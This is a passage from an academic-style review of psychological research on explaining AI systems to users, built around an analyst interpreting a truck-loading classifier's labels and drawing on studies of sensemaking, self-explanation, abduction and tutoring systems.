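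Paul Feltovich, who worked on these studies, and two colleagues later described the arguments that learners use to protect such beliefs, which they called knowledge shields. Suppose the analyst believes that the truck classifier recognizes cargo. A developer shows her a checkpoint video labeled "loading", edits out the guard, and shows her that the label changes to "parked". This is a correct contrastive explanation, backed by a test. She might still answer that the camera angle was unusual, that the guard could have been carrying something, or that the next version will fix the problem. Any of these could be true, so she can offer them in good faith and keep her belief.

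Mueller and colleagues conclude that explanations have to correct misunderstandings as well as add knowledge. They report that instructional designers have worked on ways to make learners notice when they are using a shield. For the truck classifier, a developer could choose examples that rule out the excuses, such as several checkpoints filmed from different angles with guards who are plainly empty-handed. This would probably help more than longer explanations of the original video. But the evidence on shields comes from students learning subjects such as medicine, and analysts who have no stake in a classifier may give up their beliefs about it more easily.

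### What makes people ask

The explanation a user wants also depends on what she is trying to do. Mueller and colleagues call the ten questions on their list "triggers". For each one, their review gives what the user needs to understand and what she needs to accomplish:

| Trigger | Needs to understand | Needs to accomplish |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Use | Main task |
| How does it work? | Mechanism | Feeling of satisfaction |
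| What did it just do? | Mechanism | Feeling of knowing enough |
| What does it achieve? | Function | Usefulness |
| What will it do next? | Observable behavior | Trust, reliance |
| How much effort will this take? | Usability | Main task |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | What to anticipate | Control |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Surprises | Adaptation, workarounds |
| What would it have done if x was different? | Mechanism | Curiosity, trust, reliance |
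| Why didn't it do z? | What to anticipate, surprises | Curiosity, trust, reliance |

The goals listed for "How does it work?" and "What did it just do?" are feelings. According to Ylikoski, Keil thought that the feeling of understanding signals when to stop looking for more information. Keil's experiments suggest that this feeling often comes too early when people are trying to understand mechanisms. A user who asks either question may therefore stop before she can use her mental model to predict anything. Heat maps are especially prone to this problem because they mostly answer "What did it just do?"

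The three questions linked to trust and reliance are safer in this respect because the user can often check their answers against what the system does next.

The same words can also express different questions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants instructions, so a lecture on radio waves wouldn't help her. An XAI system that answers the literal question could be just as unhelpful. The system can't answer every possible question either. Mueller and colleagues note that a complete explanation would have to cover all ten triggers, while a user may care about only one or two.

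### Finding out what users think

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do, say or draw. Mueller and colleagues complain that most studies give few details of how they did this.

One method is to ask for predictions. Muramatsu and Pratt showed people web search queries and asked them what results they expected and why. Kulesza and colleagues asked people how a classifier would label particular items, and scored their reasons. Predictions can reveal knowledge that people can't put into words. But people can predict correctly for the wrong reason, so it helps to ask for their reasons too.

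In retrospection, the researcher reviews a finished session with the user and asks what she thought the system was doing at each point. This doesn't interrupt her work, but she already knows the outcome and may mistakenly remember having expected it. The technical team at Oregon State University used both prediction and retrospection.

Unlike a fixed test, an interviewer can follow up a strange answer, but the questions can also suggest new ideas. An analyst who has never thought about movement may decide that it matters once someone asks her about it. Explaining things changed how Rozenblit and Keil's participants viewed their own understanding, so an interviewer may also alter a user's mental model while trying to record it. Kass and Finin avoided direct questions by having a system infer the user's beliefs from its dialogue with her, which they called "eavesdropping", but this method can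 miss beliefs that never come up.

Users can also draw a diagram of linked concepts. Researchers then count how many concepts, links and statements it shares with another person's diagram, such as an expert's. Suppose the expert's diagram shows that closeness and movement together lead to "loading". An analyst who draws a separate arrow from each feature to "loading" gets credit for both concepts, although she has missed that the classifier needs both at once. For a deep network, there may be no expert who can draw the correct diagram.

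Dodge and colleagues studied people who explain for an audience. They analyzed ten videos of tournaments in the strategy game StarCraft, in which 16 commentators told viewers what was happening, what might happen next, and why some things had happened and others had not. Mueller and colleagues recommend the study as a model for research on how people explain AI agents, but note that nobody had tested whether the commentators were expert explainers. The study is evidence of what commentators think viewers want to know, but doesn't show what viewers understood.

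### Scoring predictions about the trucks

Prediction tasks are easy to mis-score. Suppose testers show participants 20 truck videos and ask them to predict each of the classifier's labels before seeing it. The classifier labels 16 videos correctly: eight of loading, six of parked trucks and two of passing traffic. In four of the six parked videos, someone walks past the trucks but not between them. The remaining four of the 20 videos show a guard walking between parked trucks at a checkpoint, and the classifier wrongly labels them "loading" instead of "parked".

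Three participants with different mental models would get these scores:

| What the participant believes | Classifier right (16) | Classifier wrong (4) | All 20 | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It always gives the correct label | 16 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Close trucks and any movement nearby mean "loading" | 12 | 4 | 80% | 87.5% |
| It always says "loading" | 8 | 4 | 60% | 75% |

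The participant who thinks the classifier is always correct ties for the best overall score, although she has learned nothing about how it fails and would accept every false alarm. The participant who thinks any nearby movement counts has the rule wrong but predicts all four errors.

Averaging the two rates separates them, but it also gives 75% to a participant who answers "loading" every time. Testers should therefore report both rates and include errors that this participant would miss, such as loading that the classifier calls "parked" because a truck hides the workers.

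Testers also have to choose the videos deliberately. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a random set of 20 videos will contain one error on average, and about 36% of sets will contain none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Adding videos that the classifier gets wrong solves this problem, but it makes the classifier look less reliable than it is, and participants may carry that impression into any later task that measures trust.

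### Good results from a crude model

The main objection to this view is that a user's performance may have little to do with how good her mental model is. An analyst could adopt the rule "reject any video with a barrier in it", which might catch every checkpoint even though it has nothing to do with how the classifier works. *Running on Empty*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes how people get by with very little knowledge of mechanisms by relying on a rough sense of what causes what and on experts they have reason to believe. Mueller and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a user may prefer a simple, perhaps misleading explanation that helps her avoid errors.

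A rich mental model does not guarantee good performance. A developer may know that the training videos included no checkpoints and still not think of it when two trucks appear on the screen. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called such knowledge inert.

Ylikoski gives the objection a philosophical basis by arguing that understanding is an ability. We judge whether someone understands a thing by what she can do, which is also our only access to her internal model. Having such a model may well be one cause of the ability, but it would be a mistake to equate the two.

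The best reply uses Ylikoski's own measure. Other things being equal, he says, someone understands a thing better if she can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances. The barrier rule fails when soldiers set up a roadside stop without a barrier. An analyst who knows that movement between close vehicles produces the label can predict it in that case, and also when a mechanic walks between two broken-down trucks. Testers can find out which kind of knowledge a user has by showing her new kinds of video. If the crude rule works for everything she will ever meet, she doesn't need a better model, and the theory's supporters should accept that.

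Measuring the user's mental model separately from performance also helps identify what the user needs. An analyst who passes on the checkpoint errors may need more time or a clearer picture if she can predict them, but she needs a better explanation if she cannot.

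## Explanation as sensemaking: the naturalistic account

A prediction test measures an analyst's mental model at one moment, using videos that someone else chose. At work, she must notice on her own that something is odd, decide what to look at next, and judge when she has seen enough. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study this kind of thinking. Klein and Hoffman brought from that field a theory of how people make sense of confusing situations and a habit of treating explanation as something people do together over time.

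### Studying people at work

In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult fires and found that the commanders seldom compared options. A commander usually recognized the fire as a familiar kind, thought of an action that suits such fires, and imagined how it would go before giving the order. Klein called this the recognition-primed decision model. The model does not address what people do when they don't recognize a situation or mistake it for another.

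Klein's group studied such cases with an interview technique called the critical decision method. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army, describes it as four passes through one real incident. The interviewer finds an incident that took skill, draws up a timeline, asks about the person's thinking at each decision, and then asks what-if questions, such as what a novice might have done. For their work on sensemaking, the group changed the third pass to follow the person's understanding of the situation instead of the decisions. An interviewer using this method would ask the truck analyst about a day when the classifier fooled her, rather than ask her to rate an explanation. The questions would cover when she began to doubt the classifier and what she had made of the barrier until then.

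Mueller and colleagues also draw on Klein's work on teamwork for the idea of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share when they work together. Team members have to keep checking that they still share it and repair it when they don't. Klein and his co-authors wrote rules for machines that join such teams: a machine should be predictable, signal what it is doing, and adapt when a partner is struggling.

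If explaining works like teamwork, both sides have to adjust. A colleague explaining the truck classifier to the analyst would see her frown, ask what she had expected, and try again. A heat map doesn't adjust to whether she understood the previous one.

### Fitting data to a frame

Klein and Hoffman brought the Data/Frame model, a theory of sensemaking, to the program. Klein's firm developed it for the Army between 2001 and 2004, after an earlier model had missed important parts of the process. The researchers drew on 14 stories from their colleagues about getting lost while driving. They then compared the model with records of real incidents involving fire commanders, neonatal intensive care nurses and Navy combat teams. According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, the model has become more popular among naturalistic researchers than any other theory of sensemaking.

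A frame is a structure that a person uses to connect facts. It can be a story about what happened, a map, a script of who does what, or a plan. Data are the details the person picks out. Sieck and colleagues define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. Details bring a frame to mind, and the frame affects which details the person notices, so neither comes first. Two analysts watching the same video may therefore work from different data.

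In the checkpoint video, which is falsely labeled "loading", the analyst *adopts a frame* from one or two details that serve as anchors. She sees two trucks close together and a man walking between them, and the label has already suggested what he is doing. She then *elaborates* the frame by looking for things that fit it, such as crates, an open tailgate or a second worker. She ignores a barrier at the edge of the picture because it does not fit the frame.

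Then she *notices something that does not fit*. The man's hands are empty, and both tailgates are shut. This surprises her only because the loading frame led her to expect cargo. If she had thought the trucks were parked, his empty hands would not have surprised her.

She can now *question* the frame or *preserve* it. To preserve it, she might decide that the men have not started yet, or use one of the knowledge shields that Feltovich described. Preserving the frame is often reasonable, since real loading crews walk around with empty hands. But she risks explaining away one detail after another, like a lost driver who keeps mistaking new landmarks for the ones on the planned route.

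If her doubts grow, she may *compare* frames, in this case loading, a breakdown and a checkpoint, by looking for evidence that would distinguish them. Klein and his co-authors put the limit at three frames at a time. Finally she *replaces* the frame. The barrier she had ignored becomes an anchor, and she now sees the man as a guard and his walk as an inspection. Her goal may also change, from reporting a transfer of cargo to dropping the video. If no ready-made frame fits, she has to build one from what she knows about similar scenes.

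These activities have no fixed order, and a person may skip some of them. The analyst might reject "loading" at a glance, or question it for ten minutes and then keep it.

### Making sense of the classifier

The analyst also has to make sense of the classifier. If she believes that it recognizes cargo and then realizes that the video shows a checkpoint, the label becomes an anomaly for that belief too. Her belief about the classifier is then a second frame, which she can preserve or replace.

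An explanation from the system could help her do this, but only as further data for her to interpret. Sieck and colleagues warned designers that analysis software cannot transmit understanding directly, because analysts use their own frames to interpret whatever it displays. If a heat map highlights the gap between the trucks, an analyst who believes she is watching a loading operation may think the bright patch shows where cargo is being transferred, while one who suspects that the classifier relies on movement may see a reason to distrust the label.

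Sieck and colleagues recommended tools that support how people already make sense of things. For the truck classifier, a tool could show what most loading videos contain but this one lacks, such as an open tailgate. That would give the analyst a reason to question the frame without telling her which frame to adopt.

The model also suggests that the foil in a contrastive question comes from the asker's current frame. When the analyst asks why the label is "loading", the alternative she has in mind is whatever her frame led her to expect. A program with access to her frame could work out the foil. This would not help with a false alarm that looks right, because nothing has contradicted her frame.

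Sieck and colleagues also doubted that people carry comprehensive mental models of complex systems. They thought even experts mostly have fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect, which they assemble into a model when a situation requires it. If that is correct, asking the analyst to predict labels may measure a model that she assembles during the test. She might assemble a different one in her ordinary work, when nobody has prompted her to think about how the classifier works.

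### Experts, novices and an independent test

The Army project included small experiments. In the first year, six experts and six novices in information operations (the military work of influencing people in a conflict area) read situation reports based on real events in Bosnia. The reports arrived one at a time, with irrelevant ones mixed in. In one scenario, an unresolved sewage problem led to a cholera outbreak that spread from one refugee camp to another.

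The experts made more connections between reports and were more likely to question the quality of the information, but otherwise both groups reasoned in much the same way. Sieck and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from teaching novices to think like experts, because novices were already trying to make the right kinds of connection. By the same reasoning, an analyst new to the truck classifier probably needs to see more of its successes and failures, rather than learn a new method of reasoning. Each group had only six people, though, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference in strategy.

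In a later experiment, participants read about an incident in Kosovo, described how they understood it, and said what else they wanted to know. American forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. They cut the escort from two armored vehicles to one and then to none, and the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. The Americans had assumed that the students were deciding for themselves whether to ride, but their mothers were keeping them at home.

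| Question asked | Laypeople | Trained novices | Some field experience | Field experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why have the students stopped riding? | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| Is somebody else deciding for them? | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

Only three participants suggested that the family was responsible. Participants with field experience asked better questions but were no more likely to suggest this, perhaps because they had only a written scenario and nobody to ask. An officer in Kosovo who asked who was deciding could have investigated. Similarly, a good question about the label is of little use to the analyst unless the system can answer it.

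Sieck and colleagues also found that confidence tended to rise with experience, although they had expected experts to feel less certain than novices when the evidence was unclear. An experienced analyst may therefore ask better questions about a label and still be too sure of her first impression.

Pontis and Blandford (2015) independently tested the Data/Frame model in *Understanding "Influence"*. They asked 11 researchers in human–computer interaction, some of them master's students, to think aloud while naming current leaders and rising stars in their own field and in chemistry. The participants did most of the activities the model describes, but none replaced a frame. They formed one idea of what makes a researcher influential before they began searching, then added to it and checked candidates against it. In the model, frame and data develop together.

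Pontis and Blandford responded by extending the model, adding activities for choosing between candidates and giving the process a beginning and an end. The lack of reframing is only weak evidence against the original model, because nothing in a search for famous chemists was likely to overturn anyone's idea of fame. It is more worrying that the model was so easy to extend. If people may perform the activities in any order, and researchers can add new ones for new tasks, it is hard to think of a result that would contradict the model.

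### Three other diagrams

The 2019 review presents the Data/Frame diagram alongside three others from the psychological literature. Mueller and colleagues chose them because AI researchers have historically treated such diagrams as first drafts of a program's architecture, though the team never delivered the program DARPA wanted.

| Model | What it describes | Who takes part | Fixed start and end? |
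|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Johnson | Experts explaining statistical analysis to novices | Explainer and learner | Yes |
| Krull and Anderson | A person explaining an event to himself or herself | One person | Yes |
| Pirolli and Card | Intelligence analysts gathering and interpreting information | One person, possibly a team | Yes |
| Data/Frame | People trying to understand a complex situation | One person, possibly a team | No |

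Johnson and Johnson analyzed transcripts of conversations between experts and novices and found that the experts added new knowledge when a novice had completed part of the task. A colleague who taught the truck classifier this way would let the analyst practice judging whether vehicles are close together before introducing the effect of movement.

Krull and Anderson's diagram is a series of yes-or-no decisions that begins when a person notices an event. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it, begins similarly. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) later applied Peirce's account to people exploring an AI system. Mueller and colleagues complain that Krull and Anderson's diagram has boxes for formulating the problem and resolving it but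 leaves out the crucial part, which is what a person does at each step.

Pirolli and Card based their model on studies of intelligence analysts, which makes it the closest of the four to DARPA's own example. *Schools of sense-making* describes it as having a foraging loop, in which analysts search for information and filter it, and a sensemaking loop, in which they try to fit it into an account of what is going on. The truck analyst does both when she builds a case from many videos. When she has to decide about a single label, the classifier has already searched and filtered the information, and she may not know what it left out.

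Mueller and colleagues note that only the Data/Frame model lacks a clear beginning and end. The model therefore suits AI systems that keep learning, since each change in the system gives users something new to make sense of. Designers who build an interface around a process with a fixed end could consider the explaining finished once the explanation appears on the screen.

The review applies a looser standard to the Data/Frame model than to its rivals. Klein and Hoffman contributed to both the review and the model, and the review's complaint about Krull and Anderson also applies to their own diagram. The diagram has a box labeled "questioning the frame" but does not specify how large an anomaly must be before someone starts to question the frame. Sieck and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that how the activities work needed to be specified more precisely and in more detail.

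The Data/Frame diagram also has no explicit place for an explainer. Mueller and colleagues note that only Johnson and Johnson's model definitely involves two people, although one can read the others as describing a team, or a person and a machine. This was a considerable gap for psychologists who held that explaining is a joint activity.

### Seventy-three cases of explaining

The team addressed that gap in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), a study of 73 archival cases of people explaining something. They were most interested in explanations of complex systems and technologies. They argued that philosophers and psychologists had studied explanations as sets of statements but had paid less attention to explaining as an activity.

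They developed two models from these cases: *local explaining*, which covers why a device, such as an AI system, did something surprising, and *global explaining*, which covers how the device works. These correspond to the local and global explanations in the 2019 review, but the models focus on what the explainer and the learner do. In both, the explainer has to consider the learner's knowledge and perspective, and then find out whether she is satisfied.

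Suppose the analyst asks a colleague why the classifier labeled the checkpoint video "loading". To explain locally in this sense, he might first ask what surprised her. If she says that the man was in uniform, he learns that she thinks the classifier can recognize uniforms, and he can correct that belief before he mentions movement. If she says that the tailgates were shut, she has a different misunderstanding and needs a different answer. An XAI system that generates the same explanation in both cases skips the step of finding out what she needs.

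Klein and colleagues also reported that the cases revealed several mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what kind of explanation helps people learn. They reject the idea that explaining something to another person consists only of making a statement. The 2019 review had already disputed the related beliefs that an explanation is over once it is delivered and that only the human has to learn or change. The second belief was built into some early explanation and tutoring programs.

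However, the learner's satisfaction is a doubtful reason to stop explaining. Rozenblit and Keil's participants were satisfied with their understanding of zippers until they had to write out how zippers work. Human explainers may well stop when the listener seems satisfied, and a description of how people explain things should include that. But a system designed to do the same would give its users an illusion of understanding. It would be better for the system to check understanding in another way, for example by asking the analyst to predict the next label.

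### Field cases and controlled experiments

The team argues for studying real explanations partly because experiments with students and simplified problems have limits. Another limit is that most experiments ask people to choose between explanations the researchers have written, as *It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, points out. In daily life people seldom have such a choice and have to come up with an explanation themselves, as the analyst does when she tries to work out why the classifier was wrong.

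Results from simplified materials may also not hold for real explanations, as the Reddit experiments showed. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* calls the preference for complex answers surprising, because philosophers have long treated simplicity as a virtue.

Watching people at work can also show when they need an explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports research by co-author Lamia Alam, who found that physicians used different explanations at different stages of a diagnosis. With a simulated AI system for diagnosis, she found that explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. This fits the Data/Frame model, in which surprise prompts people to look for a better account. An experimenter who showed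 an explanation with every case and averaged the results could easily have concluded that explanations made little difference.

The 73 cases cannot support conclusions of that kind because they include no control condition. If a learner understood the device by the end, nobody knows whether she would have understood it anyway, or sooner with a different explanation. Archives are also selective, because people are more likely to record an explanation that seemed important or went well than one that left everybody slightly confused, and they may leave out the false starts.

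The same team collected the cases, interpreted them and built the models. According to Gunning and Aha, the team had formulated a naturalistic model of explanatory reasoning by 2019, before it finished collecting cases. If the models published in 2021 grew out of that earlier one, the cases could illustrate and refine them but not independently test them. Having outsiders code the cases reduces the risk that a team will interpret them to fit its own model. In the Kosovo experiment, Sieck and colleagues used two raters who did not know the hypotheses, and the raters agreed on between 81% and 100% of their judgments, depending on what they were coding.

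Vagueness is a more serious problem for DARPA's purposes. The Data/Frame model allows that an analyst who notices the barrier may either question the loading frame or explain the barrier away. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) maintained that their theory offered testable hypotheses that were not obvious. Some of its claims are testable, such as the limit of three frames at a time. But DARPA wanted to know which of two draft explanations would lead analysts to reject more checkpoint videos. The model gives a reason to prefer the draft that conflicts more sharply with the loading frame, but no way to calculate how many analysts would change their minds.

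Researchers can combine methods. The Kosovo scenario came from an interview about a real incident, and the Reddit experiment used explanations that people had written for each other. The 73 cases could supply hypotheses in the same way. For instance, developers could test whether it helps to ask analysts what surprised them before explaining a label. They could randomly assign analysts to a system that asks or to one that gives everyone the same explanation, then compare how many false alarms each group catches.

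## Self-explanation: the user as the one who explains

A colleague can give the analyst a better answer by asking what surprised her, but she still has to work out what the answer means. She has to connect it with what she has seen the classifier do, notice where it conflicts with her beliefs, and fill in whatever he left out. Educational psychologists call this effort self-explanation, and the psychology team came to believe that all explaining depends on it. If they are right, a machine should supply material that helps the user explain the system to herself, and a finished explanation may not be the most useful material.

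### The founding experiments

Michelene Chi and her colleagues described the effect in 1989. Eight college students read part of an introductory physics textbook and then talked aloud while they studied three worked examples. The examples listed steps without reasons, so students who wanted reasons had to supply their own. Four students later averaged 82% on a set of problems, and they had produced about 15 self-explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had produced about three. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a later analysis, found that students applied a principle from the text to the example in some of these self-explanations and generalized from the example in others.

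The successful students may have explained more just because they were better at physics. To test whether explaining itself helps, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain a biology text as they read it (*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, 1994). The text described the human circulatory system in 101 sentences, each on its own sheet of paper. The researchers told the students to say what new information each line gave them, how it related to what they had already read, and whether it raised a question (LearnLab's *Prompted Self-explanation* reproduces the instructions). Ten other students read the text twice without prompting.

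Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and by 22 in the unprompted group. On the hardest questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why a hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, would make oxygen distribution less efficient. Students had to infer the septum's purpose because it was not in the text.

Chi and colleagues also reconstructed each student's mental model from what the student said and drew. Half of the students began with a single-loop model, in which blood flows from the heart to the body and back. The correct model has a second loop through the lungs. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the most accurate model, compared with two of the nine unprompted students who had not started with it. The four students who explained the most all reached it.

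Extra time and hints could account for some of the prompted students' gain. They spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the text, against 1 hour 6 minutes for the others, although the second reading was supposed to make the times roughly equal. The experimenter also asked them at 22 points what a part of the system was for, which is the kind of knowledge many of the hard questions tested. Ability probably does not explain the gain, because prompted students with high and low scores on a school achievement test improved by about the same amount.

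### Why it might work

Chi and colleagues point out that a textbook leaves out most of the relationships between the parts of a system, and that including them all would make it ridiculously long. Readers have to infer the rest. About 30% of the students' self-explanations combined the text with everyday or background knowledge, and 41% combined a sentence with earlier ones. An explanation of an AI system also has to leave things for the reader to infer, since nobody would read a complete one.

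About a quarter of the self-explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences in the text contradicted the mistakes and gave students a chance to fix them. One boy believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returned to the heart first, he corrected himself.

The truck analyst has no textbook to check her explanations against. If she decides that the bright patch on a heat map marks cargo, the next bright patch will probably look like cargo to her too. Self-explanation could make her mistaken theory more detailed but no more accurate. The best argument for letting her test the classifier is that she needs a way to find out that she is wrong.

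### When explaining leads people astray

Explaining can make learning worse, even when learners are corrected regularly. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder taught 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own color, so participants could memorize that the red one was a Dax. They could also notice that one category suited cold climates and the other hot ones. For half of the participants, all ten vehicles fit this pattern. For the rest, two did not fit.

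After each answer, participants saw the correct category and either explained why the vehicle might belong to it or said aloud whatever they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers took longer to learn. After 15 rounds, 52% of them had never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers knew more about the climate pattern but less about the colors, which would have let them sort every vehicle correctly.

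A second experiment, with 164 people, gave a similar result when participants predicted who donates to charity. Those who explained each person's behavior made more errors than those who only expected to explain it later, but again only when the patterns had exceptions. Williams and colleagues concluded that explaining leads people to look for broad patterns, which helps when the patterns are reliable and hurts when they are not.

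This is a serious problem for XAI because an AI system's mistakes are often exceptions to a pattern of success. An analyst who explains fifty correct labels to herself may settle on the rule that the classifier recognizes loading, and then pay too little attention to the one label that doesn't fit. However, the experimenters chose the exceptional vehicles at random in each round, so participants had no pattern to find in them. The checkpoint errors do have a common cause, and if the analyst sees several of them together, a drive to find patterns may help her discover it.

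*Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review, notes similar trade-offs in a growing number of studies, where prompts to self-explain improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, students who had explained causal claims were later more likely to defend such claims by describing a mechanism and to ignore evidence about which things occur together. An analyst with the same habit might give a plausible account of how the classifier works without knowing how often it is wrong.

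### The "spoon feeding" picture

Early in DARPA's program, the usual picture of explaining had four steps: the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, she understands it, and her performance improves. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a paper from the psychology team and its collaborators, calls this the "spoon feeding" model. It was meant to show developers what to measure at each stage. But it treats understanding as something that happens to the user once she receives the explanation, and leaves out her own attempts to make sense of the system.

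Hoffman, Miller and Clancey (2022), in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads*, observed that much XAI research still assumed this model after the program had ended. Mueller and colleagues had already pointed out that, as a result, experimental procedures tacitly leave the user with the burden of self-explanation. Suppose analysts who see heat maps catch more false alarms than analysts who do not. The maps may have helped, but so may the effort of working out what they meant. To separate the two effects, developers could prompt half of each group to explain the labels. If the maps help only the analysts who get the prompt, installing the maps alone will not bring the expected improvement.

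The criticism applies more to some explanations than to others. With a heat map, the user has to do nearly all the inference with little help. But a warning that no training video showed a checkpoint takes only one sentence, and it would make no sense to withhold it so that the analyst could discover this herself.

### Peirce's model of abduction

The team's alternative comes from *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, in which Hoffman and colleagues went back to Peirce's writings on abduction. Logicians usually present abduction as a single inference. Given some facts D, if a hypothesis H would explain D, and no other hypothesis would explain it as well, then H is probably true. Hoffman and colleagues argue that Peirce meant an activity that takes time and includes looking for new evidence. They combined his scattered remarks into five steps, which would work as follows for an analyst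 looking at the checkpoint video:

| Step | What it involves | The truck analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Something surprising in a system that the person does not fully understand | The label is "loading", but the man's hands are empty |
| Generation | One or more possible explanations, based on what the person already knows | The classifier took him for a worker, or it reacts to any movement, or it reacts to trucks that stand close together |
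| Judgment | An estimate of how plausible each one is, with or without probabilities | Closeness alone seems unlikely, because she has seen similar pairs labeled "parked" |
| Resolution | Usually a preference for one explanation | She decides that movement is responsible |
| Extension | Further inquiry that could overturn it | She finds a video of someone walking past two parked trucks, sees the label "parked", and realizes that only movement between the trucks counts |

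The sequence resembles the Data/Frame model, though it is more linear. The spoon-feeding picture has no equivalent of the sequence's last step. Without that step, the analyst would have kept a nearly correct rule and expected false alarms whenever anyone walked by.

The team also developed a model of self-explanation called the Plausibility Cycle. In this model, a surprise leads a person to build a story about how the system works. The person then notices gaps where the story is implausible, tries to fill them, and tests the result.

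On this view, no statement, image or display is an explanation in itself. Hoffman and colleagues say their analysis explains why some XAI projects do better than others. They argue that most systems offer only local explanations and do not help users explore where the AI works and where it fails. But their analysis does not compare the projects' results. The five steps are a careful reading of Peirce that fits later psychology, but the claim that systems built around them will work better is a prediction.

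Peirce's own writings also complicate the model. He wrote that an explanation can come to a person "like a flash", which Hoffman and colleagues compare to the rapid recognition that Klein found in experts. An experienced analyst may therefore recognize a checkpoint error at once and have no use for a tool that asks her to list alternatives. People and machines also can't explore thoroughly, so both have to settle for an explanation that is good enough. Tom Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that finding the best explanation is, in general, NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

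### Exploring the truck classifier

Hoffman and colleagues advise developers to give users tools for discovering when an AI system works well, when it does not, and why. The simplest such tool lets the user change an input and run the system again. Suppose the analyst can edit the checkpoint video:

- She removes the guard, and the label changes to "parked".
- She puts the guard back but changes his uniform to overalls, and the label stays at "loading".
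- She moves him so that he walks in front of the trucks, and the label changes to "parked".
- She returns him to his original path but moves the trucks far apart, and the label changes to "passing traffic".

These four tests reveal almost the whole rule. The second is a semifactual, a change that leaves the outcome unchanged. It is as informative as the others because it rules out the idea that the classifier recognizes uniforms.

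White and Garcez objected in 2021 that counterfactuals explain little because they do not supply a causal model. The psychology team replied that this assumes an explanation is complete once the user has received and understood it. A counterfactual also shows the user that she can explore, and how. The objection has some force against a system that displays one counterfactual and stops, but less when the user can run a series of tests and build a causal model from the results.

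Another method is to compare failures with successes. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* includes a scale of how well explanations support sensemaking, and it ranks examples of failures above examples of successes because failures allow users to reject hypotheses. Eight correctly labeled loading videos fit both the theory that the classifier recognizes cargo and the theory that it reacts to movement. A single checkpoint video with no cargo, mislabeled as loading, would refute the first theory. But a user needs to know how the system normally behaves before she can learn from a failure. Otherwise the failures may frustrate her and make her distrust a system that is usually right.

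Replaying an old case is useful when the outcome came too quickly to think about. The operator in DARPA's drone example could replay a mission, stop before each decision, predict what the drone would do, and then watch. If developers later retrain the system, the operator could replay the same mission to see whether the old mistakes are gone.

Exploration becomes much harder as the number of features grows. A set of n features that can each be present or absent has 2ⁿ combinations. The truck classifier's two features give four, but 20 features would give more than a million. Changing one feature at a time takes only n tests, but the results can mislead. For example, a different classifier might label trucks that are near each other "loading" if there is movement between them or an open tailgate. In a real loading video with both, the analyst could remove the movement and see no change, then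 restore it, shut the tailgate and again see no change. She would conclude that neither feature matters, although either is enough to produce the label. Users therefore need guidance about what to try.

### Lessons from tutoring systems

Intelligent tutoring systems adapt their teaching to the individual student, and the researchers who built them had to provide this kind of guidance decades before XAI began. In a 2021 paper on those systems, Clancey and Hoffman argue that an effective tutor must help users compare cases, combine fragments of knowledge into more general structures, and reflect on their experience. For the truck classifier, a tutor might show the analyst a loading video and a checkpoint video side by side, ask what they have in common, and pick a third video to test her answer.

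Users of the older systems also misinterpreted explanations and needed a dialog to correct their misunderstandings. One mistake could lead to another until the user could no longer recover. Unwanted help annoyed them. The psychology team inferred that an XAI system needs a teaching plan based on a theory of how people learn. They acknowledged that this was a lot to ask of developers who did not think of themselves as building tutors.

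A tutor also needs some idea of what the student believes. Hoffman and colleagues describe a physics tutor by Maxim Makatchev and colleagues that treated a student's essay as a fragmentary and possibly incorrect proof, inferred the most plausible way to complete it, and used the completed proof to guide its teaching. The program, rather than the student, did the abductive reasoning. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a program's model of a student can be useful without accurately describing how the student thinks, a distinction that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s often overlooked.

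In 2020, Hoffman and colleagues thought it was too much to ask XAI developers to build systems that could also hold a meaningful dialog. Building conversational systems has since become much easier. Vanacore, Baker and colleagues (2026) report that generative AI has sped up the development of tutors that talk with students, whereas earlier ones such as AutoTutor were expensive to author.

A fluent tutor still has to know its subject, and the analogy with tutoring is weaker on this point. *Comprehension, Correction and Competence* (Schmid, 2024) distinguishes XAI, which helps people understand a machine-learning model, from tutoring systems, which help them understand a field of knowledge. Clancey's GUIDON could check a medical student's reasoning against Mycin's rules, but a deep network usually has no such rules. A chatbot could discuss the truck classifier fluently with the analyst and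 still be wrong about why the classifier chose "loading". The chatbot would be more reliable if it ran the edited videos through the classifier and discussed the results.

### Learning from an AI system's advice

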